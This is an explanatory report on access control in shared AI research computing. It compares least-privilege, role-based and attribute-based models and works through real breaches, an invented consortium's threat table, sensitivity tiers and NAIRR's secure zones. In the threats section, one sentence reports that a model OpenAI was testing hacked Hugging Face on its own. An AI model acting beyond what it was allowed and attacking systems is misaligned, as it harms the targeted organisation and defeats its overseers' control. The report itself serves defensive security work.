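# Access controls for shared AI research computing: least-privilege, role-based and attribute-based models compared

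## What access control does in a shared AI research system

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what on a computer system. It includes the rules, the people who set them, and the software that applies them whenever someone opens a file or starts a program. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) wrote that the original purpose of access control was to stop one user, whether malicious or careless, from harming others. He counted destroying data, copying another person's data, and slowing the machine down for everybody as harms.

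A shared AI research system is a pool of computing power, data and trained models that several institutions use together. Institutions pool these resources partly because they are expensive. Isambard-AI, the British national AI supercomputer in Bristol, cost more than £200 million including its data centre, according to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024). In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gathers computing time, datasets, models and software from many contributors. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, says the programme is backed by 13 other federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental partners and has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students. Few hospitals would contribute patient records, and few companies an unreleased model, if all of those people could read them, so somebody has to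 decide who may do what with each part of the pool.

### The parts of the system

A single training run uses most parts of a shared research system. A researcher signs in through a command line, a notebook page in a web browser or a programming interface. She submits a job, meaning a program plus a request for machines and time, to a job scheduler such as Slurm. The scheduler queues the job until machines are free, then starts it on computers with accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training. The running program reads datasets and model weights from shared storage and writes its results back there. Model weights are the numbers a model acquired in training. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, given the hardware. Staff use administrative tools to create accounts, change quotas, install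 software and read logs.

*High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts these parts into four zones by function. A companion document covers who may enter each zone. The last column below follows its draft, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025). Guo, Licata and colleagues published the final version in May 2026.

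| Functional zone | Parts | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login servers, web portals, data-transfer servers | All authorised users and administrators |
| Management | Job scheduler, configuration and monitoring servers, other administrative tools | Administrators only |
| Computing | Accelerators and the computers that house them | Administrators, and users on the machines that the scheduler has assigned to them |
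| Data storage | Storage servers with datasets, model weights and results | Administrators only; users see the files as folders but cannot log in to the servers |

The draft adds that access rights in one zone do not necessarily carry over to another. Permission to sign in, for example, does not by itself allow someone to use an accelerator.

A small system has the same basic parts as a large one. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster with 26 accelerators at two Austrian sites, compared with 5,448 at Bristol, and a team of about one and a half full-time posts. Researchers at partner institutions can also send text to a language model over the web with a key and no cluster account, a route that is easy to overlook in the zone picture. This was the most-used interface. Using a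 model and copying its weights are therefore separate matters for access control, even though both depend on the same files.

### The parties

The resource owner is the organisation that is responsible for a resource and sets the conditions of its use. One system often has several owners. In NAIRR, for instance, the Department of Energy contributes computing time and the National Institutes of Health contribute biomedical data, some of it under controlled access. Partner institutions employ or teach the users and confirm their identities. Each project has a principal investigator (PI), the researcher responsible for it, who usually decides who joins. Researchers and students do most of the computing, and students in particular tend to stay only for one course or thesis.

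Administrators keep the system running and have its most powerful permissions. NIST's draft advises administrators with root access (unrestricted control of a machine) to keep a separate, ordinary account for everyday computing. At Isambard-AI, no administrator controls every service and zone (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*).

Automated jobs are the only non-human party. They run on a schedule or in response to an event, often under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. On the Austrian cluster, a single service account starts all the jobs that serve language models. Software agents, which are AI systems that act on the computer for a user, make this party harder to identify because commands come from the same account whether the person or the agent gave them, as *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted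 Behavior* (2026) observes.

### An invented consortium

In an invented example, two universities, a national laboratory and a company share one AI research system. It has 2,000 users, of whom 1,100 are from University A, 600 from University B, 220 from the laboratory and 80 from the company. They work on 300 projects, half as many as NAIRR has supported. The average project has ten members, so there are 3,000 project memberships, and the average user belongs to 1.5 projects.

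The consortium has two computing sites, one at University A and one at the laboratory. University B contributes a collection of hospital scans, and the company contributes the weights of an unreleased model. The consortium sorts all its resources into three tiers by sensitivity, and each tier has one set of access rules. The consortium and all its figures are fictitious.

### Authentication and authorisation

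Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes a wall around each thing that needs protection, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard must be able to identify visitors reliably and must know who may enter. Authentication establishes who a subject is, and authorisation then determines what the authenticated subject may do.

A request to a language model on the Austrian cluster passes through both authentication and authorization. The researcher's program sends the request along with her key. A checking service looks up the key and returns the user and project it belongs to, or an error if the key is invalid. The cluster also removes any identity details the program attached, so nobody can get in by entering another person's name. After authentication, the gateway in front of the models checks whether the model is private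 and, if so, whether the user is on its access list. It also checks whether her project has used up its daily or weekly allowance of text. A researcher with a valid key can still be refused at this stage.

Different organisations can carry out the two steps. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a multi-country platform for scientific AI that accepts logins from outside identity providers, which are organisations or services that authenticate people and vouch for facts about them. The platform then authorises users itself by role and group, at levels ranging from a short demonstration to full use. The invented consortium needs to divide the steps in the same way. University A can vouch that someone is its doctoral student, but it has no authority to decide whether she may read University B's scans.

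### The access matrix

In authorisation, a subject is a person, program or job that requests something. A resource is anything the system grants access to, such as processor time, a dataset, model weights or an administrative function. An action is a kind of operation, such as reading, writing, running or deleting. A permission is the right to perform one action on one resource or class of resources, so reading the scans and deleting them require separate permissions.

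Lampson arranged these in a table, the access matrix. Each subject has a row, each resource has a column, and the cell where they meet lists the actions that the subject may perform on the resource. (His own words were "domain" for the subject and "object" for the resource.) Take a project at University A that trains a new model on the hospital scans and compares it with the company's model. Every night an automated job tests the company's model on public questions. Part of the matrix might look like this:

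| Subject | Hospital scans | Company's model weights | Accelerator time, University A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | read | none | submit jobs |
| PI | read; grant read to members | query | submit jobs; cancel the project's jobs |
| Nightly test job | none | read | run for up to two hours |

"Query" here means sending the model questions and getting answers back, with no way to copy the weights.

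The "grant read" entry differs from the rest because it lets its holder give permissions to others, so the matrix can change without an administrator's involvement. Lampson's version also had such rights, and the owner of a file could add entries to other subjects' rows. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difficulty by asking whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could get at file X. The answer depends on O'Hara's permissions on the file, whether O'Hara can change those permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. The nightly job raises a related worry. If the PI can rewrite the job's program, she can make it copy the weights to a folder of her own, regardless of what her own cell allows.

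Systems don't store the whole matrix, because most of its cells are empty. With just one folder per project, the consortium's matrix would have 2,000 × 300 = 600,000 cells. If only members may open a project's folder, the 3,000 memberships would fill 0.5% of them. Lampson noted that real matrices are similarly sparse and described more compact forms. One stores each column with its resource as an access control list, which records who may do what to that resource. Another stores each row with its subject as a set of tickets that the subject cannot forge, which he called capabilities. The Austrian cluster's lists of who may use each private model are access control lists.

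### Least privilege and its companions

The usual guidance for making the decisions recorded in the matrix is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, which can reach no further than the permissions of whoever makes it. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to examine. Their wording sets no time limit, but in current practice a subject should usually hold a permission only for as long as the task lasts. This is one reason Alam and colleagues base all access to Isambard-AI on short-lived credentials.

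Least privilege explains the "none" entries in the matrix above. The student does not need the company's weights to train a model on scans. The nightly job uses public questions and does not need the scans, even though it belongs to the PI's project and it would be easy to let it run with all her permissions.

Three of the other principles are also important. Fail-safe defaults, or deny by default, means that a subject has no access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator makes a mistake in a rule that grants access, a legitimate user is refused and complains. A mistake in a rule that excludes people lets the wrong person in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

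Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every resource, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of caching earlier answers to save time, because those answers can become outdated. The Austrian team's cluster caches the result of a key check for 60 seconds, so a key could work for up to a minute after someone revokes it, unless the revocation also clears the cache. The team decided against using a cached copy of the directory of group memberships, because changes would have taken minutes to hours to reach the machines.

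Separation of privilege means that a sensitive act needs two keys, which different people or programs can hold, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can trigger it. When someone on the Austrian cluster asks to add a project member or raise a storage quota, the public web service only records the request. A separate program carries it out after approval, and the web service has no credentials for the cluster. Separating the people involved, as well as the programs, requires a further rule that nobody approves their own request. Rules that stop one person from completing a sensitive act alone are called separation of duty.

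The remaining four principles are that mechanisms should be simple, designs should not depend on secrecy, users should share as little machinery as possible, and controls should be easy to use. A shared cluster is in some tension with the third, since its users depend on one scheduler and one storage system.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". On research computers, complete mediation has probably struggled partly because of concerns about speed. Guo and colleagues note in the 2024 guide that users may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow the machine.

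Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review but may still be acceptable. The Austrian team ruled out Docker, a popular tool for packaging programs, for users' jobs because it relies on a background process with root privileges. They kept it for the jobs that serve language models, which ordinary users do not control and which all start under a single trusted service account. This gives the serving jobs more privilege than they strictly need, but the team knows where that extra privilege is and who holds it.

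### Two ways to reach the goal

Least privilege is a goal that doesn't specify how to write the access rules. With 2,000 users and 300 projects, the consortium cannot fill in the cells by hand, so it needs a general way to decide what goes in them.

Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, such as project member or principal investigator, and each person gets the permissions of their assigned roles. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control*, this spares administrators from listing permissions user by user, which is costly and prone to error.

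Attribute-based access control (ABAC) grants or denies each request by applying rules to attributes, which are recorded facts about the subject, the resource, the action and the circumstances. In an example from NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control*, one rule lets every nurse practitioner in a cardiology department view heart patients' records, so a newly hired nurse practitioner needs no new rule.

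Role-based and attribute-based models can both give people more access than they need. The consortium could create a "researcher" role that opens all 300 project folders, or write a rule that opens them to anyone who works or studies at a partner institution. Both would be valid uses of the models, but either would let a student with one project read 299 folders she doesn't need.

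## Listing what can go wrong: misuse, leakage, corruption and theft

Before writing rules, the people who run a shared system list the harms they want to prevent and identify which permission each one depends on. Misuse means using computing time for purposes its owner has not approved. Leakage means that data reach people who should not have them, whether or not anyone intended it. Corruption means that someone changes or destroys data or a model. Theft means that someone deliberately copies data, model weights or login credentials without permission.

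An outsider with a stolen login, a careless member or a malicious insider can cause any of these harms. An attacker may also break into a partner institution and exploit the trust that other institutions place in it. Software agents are a threat too. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI firm Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

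Least privilege should limit the damage, whoever causes it. If every project in the invented consortium has its own folder and an equal share of the accelerator time, a thief with an average user's login can reach 1.5 of the 300 projects, or 0.5% of the folders and the time. If all 2,000 users could work in every project, any stolen login would give access to all the folders and all the time. Attackers on real systems have sometimes got past such limits.

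### Misuse of computing time

Anyone with permission to submit jobs can turn expensive accelerators to private use, such as mining cryptocurrency while the machine's owner pays for the electricity. Login servers allow small amounts of computing outside the scheduler, and Guo and colleagues warn that people can abuse this.

In May 2020 attackers broke into nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres at research institutions in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020). They used stolen SSH credentials, the passwords or keys that researchers use to log in to remote machines. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported that the credentials apparently came from university staff in Canada, China and Poland who had legitimate accounts. The attackers then seem to have used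 a flaw in system software to gain root access and install a cryptocurrency-mining program, according to De Maesschalck's *European supercomputers hacked to mine Monero* (2020).

Infosecurity Magazine reported that the University of Edinburgh took its ARCHER supercomputer offline and had to replace every password and SSH key. *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (The Block, 2020) reports that the university denied its own case involved cryptocurrency mining. In the same article, the security team of EGI, a European federation of computing centres, describes the attacker as "hopping from one victim to another" with stolen credentials.

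Narrower permissions would at most have reduced the damage. The stolen accounts belonged to researchers who needed to log in and submit jobs, so a least-privilege review would probably have approved those permissions. A cap on each project's computing time would have limited the attackers while they were ordinary users, but they could have bypassed it once they had root access. Stronger authentication would probably have helped more. Guo and colleagues recommend asking for a second proof of identity at login, and the short-lived credentials used at Isambard-AI give a thief less time to use them. Restricting each account to the sites its owner was using might also have slowed the attackers' movement between centres.

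The stolen accounts show that each member of a consortium is exposed to its partners' security failures. If University B loses control of its researchers' keys, the thief can use the national laboratory's accelerators without attacking the laboratory itself.

A member can misuse computing time less noticeably by training a model that her project's approval does not cover, perhaps for a private company or for another project that has run out of time. She needs no stolen login, and her job looks like any other long training run. Access rules can limit how much time she diverts by requiring every job to name a project with a fixed allowance and an end date, so that she can use only what her own projects have left. However, a scheduler cannot easily detect a model's purpose, so somebody has to check the usage records and ask what the model is for. This misuse can also affect other users. Guo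 and colleagues list programs unrelated to a system's mission among the causes of slowdowns and even complete outages.

### Leakage of data

Data leaks when someone who can read it can also move it to where others can reach it, such as through a download, a shared folder or a public link. The person responsible is often a member who is careless rather than malicious. Nath, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and 10 administrators at 11 research universities and a national laboratory for *It's almost like Frankenstein*. They found that informal sharing based on trust often went on alongside the formal rules, and that people complained that access controls were too coarse for their work. Four of the researchers were not at all familiar with access control, and none was more than "somewhat" familiar. A sample this small can show that such habits exist but not how common they are.

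An AI researcher at Microsoft caused a leak of this kind by posting a link to the company's cloud storage in a public code repository. The link was meant to let outsiders download open-source image-recognition models. It contained an access token, a string of characters that gives anyone who holds it certain permissions without a login. The token gave access to the entire 38-terabyte storage account rather than just the models, according to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*. Microsoft (2023) found that the account held backups of two former employees' computers and their internal messages, but no customer data.

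The security firm Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft shut off access two days later. iTnews dates the start of the exposure to July 2020, while Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) gives October 2021, so the link was open for at least 20 months. Microsoft's scanning system had detected the link, but the company dismissed the finding as a false alarm.

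Narrower permissions would have prevented almost all of this leak. The creator of such a token can limit it to one file, to read-only access, to certain network addresses and to a set period. A token limited to the models would have shared only what the researcher intended. Microsoft also recommends that tokens last an hour or less, which is less practical here because a download link on a public page has to keep working. If public files were kept in a separate storage account, even a long-lived, overly broad token would expose nothing private.

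Data can leak even when permissions are set correctly. Guo and colleagues point out that a finished job can leave data in an accelerator's memory, where the next user's job might find it, so administrators should clear the machines between jobs. File names, sizes and dates can also be revealing. If University B put patients' names in its scan file names, anyone who could list the folder would learn who had been in hospital, even without permission to open the scans.

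### Corruption of data and models

Corruption depends on permission to write or delete, and it often happens without an attacker. Guo and colleagues write that many research systems hold too much data to back up users' files by default, and that accidentally deleting a folder can destroy it permanently. They suggest making data read-only as one protection. For a shared dataset, this barely restricts researchers, because they can train a model on the hospital scans without changing them. Only the few people at University B who maintain the collection need to write to it.

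Write access also allows deliberate tampering. Altered training data can affect every model later trained on it, and altered weights affect everyone who loads the file. The change may go unnoticed for a long time because a model with altered weights may still produce plausible answers. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, lets users check that the file is still the one its owner released. This works only if the person who can change the file cannot also change the published hash.

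Microsoft's token created a risk of tampering as well as a leak. Wiz's researchers told Redmondmag that it granted full control instead of read-only access, so anyone with the link could have deleted or overwritten files in the account. Downloading a model requires only read permission, so a narrower token would have removed this risk too.

In August 2025 a ransomware group broke into the Epidemiology Division of the University of Hawaii Cancer Center and encrypted research files. Ransomware encrypts files so that their owner cannot use them, and the attackers then demand payment. The attack potentially exposed the personal data of more than 1.2 million people, including some who had taken part in past studies, according to ThaiCERT's *University of Hawaii Cancer Center Reports Data Breach* (2026). The encryption also delayed system recovery and the university's assessment of the breach.

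How much narrower permissions would have helped depends on which account the attackers controlled. Ransomware running under a researcher's account can encrypt only the files that the researcher has permission to change, so read-only collections would survive. Files from finished studies are good candidates for read-only access because nobody should still be editing them. If the attackers had administrator rights, narrower permissions would have made little difference, and the centre would have needed backups that its own administrators could not erase.

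### Theft of weights, data and credentials

To steal a file, a thief needs permission to read it or access to an account that has that permission. Model weights are attractive because copying them costs almost nothing compared with training the model, and the owner cannot take the copy back. The most useful rule is to limit how many people and programs can read them. The consortium's nightly test job can read the company's weights, and so can anyone able to rewrite its program and any administrator with root access on the machine that stores them.

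Someone who steals a credential gains every permission attached to it, so its value to a thief depends on how much access it gives and how long it stays valid. People leave keys in program files, job records and backups, where anyone who can read the folder can copy them. An administrator who can issue new credentials can gain access without stealing one.

#### The Framingham Heart Study

The Framingham Heart Study has followed the health of several generations of volunteers in Massachusetts since 1948. On 8 September 2024 an attacker got into one of its servers, compressed a set of files and copied them to an outside system. Staff cut off the server less than an hour after the copying began, but by then the attacker had the files. They contained information relating to all 15,448 participants, living and dead, according to Boston University's *BU and Federal Investigation Underway into Hacking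 of Framingham Heart Study Data*. The information may have included medical details, and it included Social Security numbers for fewer than 2% of living participants.

In an official filing in Maine, however, Boston University dated the breach to 26 August and counted 6,835 people. The lower figure may leave out participants who have died. If the earlier date is right, the attacker had almost two weeks before anyone noticed.

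The attacker exploited a security vulnerability, which staff later patched, and stole files that were not encrypted, according to the Framingham Heart Study's letter to participants. Tighter permissions for researchers would probably not have prevented the break-in, since the attacker did not, as far as anyone has reported, use an account with too much access. Tighter permissions might have reduced the loss if they had kept some of the files off that server. Some participants had earlier asked the study to remove their Social Security numbers from its records, and the attacker did not get those numbers.

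#### UK Biobank

In April 2026, sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace, advertised health data from UK Biobank, a charity that gives approved researchers access to data on 500,000 volunteers. Three listings appeared to offer records of individual participants. *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026) reports that at least one dataset seemed to cover all 500,000. The data did not include names or contact details. The marketplace removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

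Answering questions after his statement, the minister called the incident "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation" (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). But the investigation that UK Biobank (2026) published in June reported that in one case a postgraduate researcher who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's credentials. In another, a temporary employee had done much the same, and the remaining case was still unexplained. These accounts come from the hospitals concerned, and UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify them.

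The data then left through a gap in the export rules. UK Biobank had finished marking the data files on its online research platform as non-downloadable in August 2024. Researchers could still download their own results, which they need for publication, and no system checked whether a results file contained results. UK Biobank believes the people involved modified participants' records and exported them as results.

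Narrower permissions could have reduced the damage, but they would not have stopped the account sharing, in which the wrong person used permissions that had been correctly assigned to the account. Giving each project only the health measures it needed would have left less data to take, although many studies need data on all the participants. A separate export permission, granted only after someone inspects the file, would have addressed the decisive step of moving data off the platform. UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers and decided not to reopen it without such a check. It expected to begin with manual inspection, which is slow and expensive at its scale, and to introduce an automated system in early 2027.

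In what may be a much larger theft, a hacker allegedly took more than 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China, which serves over 6,000 clients, according to Yee in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. If the allegation is true, a single break-in may have exposed many organisations that had only the computing centre in common.

### Where access rules stop working

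Access rules cannot do much about authorised users who copy what they are allowed to read. A program has to copy a file into memory to read it, so the system can control only where that copy goes next. An export check may catch a table of patient records, but it will not catch someone photographing a screen. Revoking a user's access does not remove copies that have already left the system. For years UK Biobank let approved researchers download data to their own computers, and it must now ask many of them to confirm that they have deleted the files, and audit some of the answers. Beyond that it has to rely on contracts and penalties, such as the bans it imposed on the hospitals in the April case. Where the work allows it, giving people answers to their queries is safer than giving them files.

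Flaws in system software are a different problem because the software that enforces the rules has failed. An attacker who controls the operating system can open files regardless of their permissions. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, root access on a single computing server may amount to root access on the whole system. Administrators have to respond with other measures, including prompt patching, separate networks and monitoring.

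Encryption gives some further protection. According to Guo and colleagues, even an administrator cannot read stored files if only a user or project group holds the key. But a training job has to decrypt its data to use it, so an attacker who controls the machine at that moment can probably still read it.

Physical access also bypasses the rules. A person who carries off a disk does not have to log in, and an attack on the power supply or cooling stops everybody's jobs regardless of their permissions. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) mentions Iranian drone attacks on data centres owned by Amazon. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk but does not prevent physical damage. Guo and colleagues note that some organisations keep their backups in the same area as the original data, where one fire or flood could destroy both. The consortium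 could store a copy of the hospital scans at each of its two sites, provided that University B agrees and the same access rules apply to both copies.

### The consortium's threat table

For each harm, the consortium needs to name the resource at risk, the permission that makes the harm possible and a rule that limits it. Some permissions must stay because the work depends on them. For example, the doctoral student cannot train a model without reading the scans, so the rule limits what she can take out of the system.

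The PI could rewrite the nightly test job to copy the company's weights, so the consortium requires a second person, from the company, to approve any change to the job's program.

A compromised partner could do the most damage. An attacker who took over University A's login service could pose as 1,100 of the 2,000 users, or 55%, compared with 4% for the company's. To limit this, the consortium lets each partner vouch only for its own people, and the consortium itself records who belongs to which project. The attacker could still impersonate existing members, but could not add an invented student to the project that uses the scans.

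| Harm | Resource | Permission needed | Limiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: an outsider mines cryptocurrency with a stolen login | Accelerator time | Submit jobs | Every job names a project with a fixed allowance; logins expire within hours |
| Misuse: a member trains an unapproved model | Accelerator time | Submit jobs | The allowance ends with the project; somebody outside the project reviews unusually large runs |
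| Leakage: a member posts an over-broad public link | Project folders | Read files and create links | A link opens one folder, for reading only, and expires |
| Leakage: an authorised user exports patient data as results | Hospital scans | Read and export | Only project members read the scans; a second person inspects each export |
| Corruption: someone deletes the collection by accident | Hospital scans | Delete | Only University B's maintainers can delete, and a second maintainer must approve |
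| Corruption: an insider tampers with the model | Company's model weights | Write | Only the company can replace the file; each job checks its hash before loading it |
| Theft: an insider copies the model | Company's model weights | Read, or change a program that reads | Researchers can only query; the company approves changes to the test job |
| Theft: an administrator issues a credential for private use | Login credentials | Create credentials | A second administrator approves each new credential; those who issue them cannot read the scans or weights |
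| Any of the four, through a compromised partner | Everything that partner's users can reach | Confirm users' identities | Each partner vouches only for its own people; the consortium keeps the project lists |

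## Sorting data, models and computing into tiers

The consortium's threat table has a separate rule for nearly every resource. That works for a handful of resources but not for thousands of files. A single set of rules would be simpler, but it would be too strict for most projects or too loose for the rest.

If a second person had to inspect every file that leaves the system, as the consortium requires for the hospital scans, most of the inspection time would go on coursework and public data. Only 15 of the 300 projects use the scans or run jobs on the company's weights. If each project exports four files a month and an inspection takes half an hour, inspecting files from those 15 projects would take 30 hours a month. Inspecting files from all 300 would take 600 hours, or about four full-time jobs.

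Strict rules are especially hard to apply in teaching. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample request for a class of 150 students who each use a notebook for six hours a week. Researchers who work with controlled data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must contact a university office before giving even one student access, according to Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data*. If that check took 20 minutes per student, the class would need 50 hours of staff time before its first lesson. But rules loose enough for the class, such as unrestricted downloads for anyone with a partner login, would open the scans to all 2,000 users.

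The usual compromise is a small number of tiers, such as the consortium's three.

### Rating resources and choosing the tier

In the consortium, each resource's owner rates the harm that would result if someone disclosed, altered or misused it, giving each of the three a separate rating. Low means a nuisance the project can fix itself. Moderate means damage to other projects or a broken contract. Severe means harm to people outside the system or an irreversible loss. The highest of the three ratings decides the tier, because an average would hide the worst harm. For example, a leak of patients' scans harms them even if the files are hard to alter.

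| Resource | If disclosed | If altered | If misused | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, read-only copies | low | low | low | Open |
| Small computing allowance for a course | low | low | low | Open |
| Public datasets, master copies | low | moderate | low | Controlled |
| Large computing allowance | low | low | moderate | Controlled |
| Queries to the company's model | moderate | low | moderate | Controlled |
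| Hospital scans | severe | moderate | severe | Restricted |
| Company's model weights | severe | severe | severe | Restricted |

Public datasets appear twice, as a master copy and as a read-only copy, because the highest-rating rule would otherwise shut students out of them. Tampering with a master copy could spoil the work of everyone who uses it, so few people should be able to reach it. A read-only copy can be replaced from the master in minutes. The company's model also appears twice, once for queries and once for its weights. Each administrative function gets the rating of the most sensitive thing it reaches, so the tool that creates logins is in the restricted tier.

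Owners have a reason to rate resources too high, because they take the blame for a leak while researchers put up with the delays. The consortium therefore asks owners to explain in writing, for every moderate or severe rating, who would be harmed and how, and sets a date for reviewing the rating. If the owner misses the date, the resource stays in its tier, but a committee of all four partners takes over the decision. New resources start in the restricted tier, in keeping with deny by default, and the owner has ten working days to rate them.

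Each tier then needs entry conditions, a working environment, export rules and someone with the power to reclassify.

| | Open | Controlled | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 240 | 45 | 15 |
| Entry conditions | Partner login and a short introduction | Also a named project with an end date, which the resource owner has approved | Also a signed agreement, yearly training and the owner's approval of each person |
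| Working environment | Notebooks and ordinary jobs, with internet access | Ordinary jobs, with internet access only to listed sites | A separate workspace for each project, with no internet access |
| Export | Free | The PI approves | Someone outside the project inspects each file |
| Who may move a resource to a lower tier | Nobody needs to | The owner and a data steward from another partner | The owner and a data steward from another partner, after an export review |

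A project belongs to the highest tier of any data, model or computing it uses. "Open" describes how easily people can join, but a project's folder stays closed to non-members in every tier. With ten members per project, the restricted tier has 150 memberships, so at most 150 people, or 7.5% of users, have to meet its conditions.

The owner or any administrator can move a resource to a higher tier at once, because the move is urgent if someone has discovered a problem. Moving it to a lower tier requires two people from different institutions, because nobody can recall a file after the public has downloaded it. PIs cannot reclassify anything alone, even the results of their own projects.

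### NAIRR's two tiers

In its 2022 interim report, the NAIRR Task Force, which Congress created to plan the national system, proposed several levels of access if NAIRR was to hold sensitive data. They ranged from a "green-zone" open to all users to secure enclaves, which are isolated environments for working with sensitive data or algorithms. Everyone would use a single login for the generally available resources, and people doing sensitive research would get further access. The task force also suggested exempting very simple classroom exercises from security training.

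The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed at least two levels, NAIRR-Open and NAIRR-Secure. Each level would have its own uniform security and access policies. NAIRR-Open would favour ease of use and suit classrooms, while NAIRR-Secure would favour data security and suit protected government data. The Task Force called these levels zones, but they are tiers because they differ by sensitivity, whereas NIST's zones differ by function, such as storage or management.

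Uniform rules would let a researcher learn one set of conditions and work with any provider in the tier, but they would not override the resource owners. For resources that the government owns or controls, the Task Force wanted NAIRR to send researchers through the existing approval process. A specialised provider would run NAIRR-Secure and obtain any security authorisation a data owner required.

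#### What the pilot built

The NAIRR Pilot began in January 2024 with separate focus areas for open and secure research, according to the Regenstrief Institute, one of its partners. The pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that privacy and security capabilities were set for each resource and might differ between providers, so the two areas were not uniform tiers.

NIH and the Department of Energy lead the secure part of the NAIRR pilot. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, its goals included gathering examples of secure resources, working out what a future NAIRR Secure would need, and studying how tools could work across the open and secure parts. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used NAIRR Secure resources to develop models that automate cancer reports, as described in OpenMined's *One Year In*.

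In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed one secure enclave among the pilot's federally supported resources. It belongs to the National Secure Data Service, a planned government service for linking and analysing official data. The service is still evaluating the enclave as a prototype, according to NCSES's *About the NSDS*. Companies have offered other secure services, including Microsoft tools for computing that complies with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. NSF says NAIRR Secure is currently "exploring" secure infrastructure. The pilot therefore seems to have separate secure resources, and the common secure tier in the 2023 plan has yet to appear.

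#### What the operations centre is to do

In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). By then the NAIRR pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. NSF says the centre will coordinate the providers, bring together their computing, data and models, run a national web portal, support users and take over suitable functions from the pilot.

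The centre's duties also include access policy. In its call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF asked the future centre to set security requirements for users, partners and resources, and to help decide which datasets NAIRR should accept. The centre could then write common rules for a secure tier. But the award does not pay for buying or running the machines researchers use, so other organisations would have to provide the enclaves. The Task Force had estimated that NAIRR needed $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for resources. NSF did not mention a secure tier when it announced the centre. It plans to review the centre's performance after 24 months.

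#### Duplicated facilities and smaller institutions

A secure tier is expensive if it requires buying and staffing a second system, but restricted and open work can sometimes share hardware. Oak Ridge and the Department of Veterans Affairs analysed veterans' health records on the Summit supercomputer using the CITADEL security framework, according to insideHPC's *Oak Ridge Lab and Veterans Affairs Use Summit Supercomputer Security Framework* (2022). The San Diego centre has added an environment for controlled NIH data to a shared university cluster, according to Bruch's *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* (2026).

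Designing, documenting and approving a secure environment takes money and time even when the hardware is shared. The contract to build a testbed for the National Secure Data Service's enclave was worth almost $9 million, according to America's DataHub's *Secure Compute Environment Testbed for a National Secure Data Service*. America's DataHub also notes that the project's tight timetable for security authorisation left less time for other tasks.

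Costs like these could exclude smaller institutions. In 2022 the Task Force warned that full approval under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, could be prohibitive for potential providers. It suggested requiring full approval only where the law requires it, mainly for sensitive government data, and applying only the necessary parts of the standard to lower-risk resources. Congress has also ordered a pilot programme of secure enclaves to help regional universities meet data-security rules, according to the legal text on govinfo. Award winners are to develop templates for policies and security plans for others to build on.

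Small institutions can also use another institution's enclave. University B has no computing site in the consortium, so its researchers sign in to restricted workspaces at University A or the national laboratory. They must meet the same entry conditions as everyone else, but University B doesn't have to build its own secure facility.

### The Five Safes and export review

Both Task Force reports recommend the Five Safes, a framework from the United Kingdom for deciding whether a use of sensitive data is safe enough. It covers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs (called "exports" in the interim report). EOSC-ENTRUST, a European project to connect secure research environments, also uses the framework.

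An access rule can enforce only part of each.

| Dimension | What people have to judge | What an access rule can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Whether the research is lawful and worthwhile | No access without a current approval |
| Safe people | Whether a researcher is competent and honest | No access without a signed agreement and recent training |
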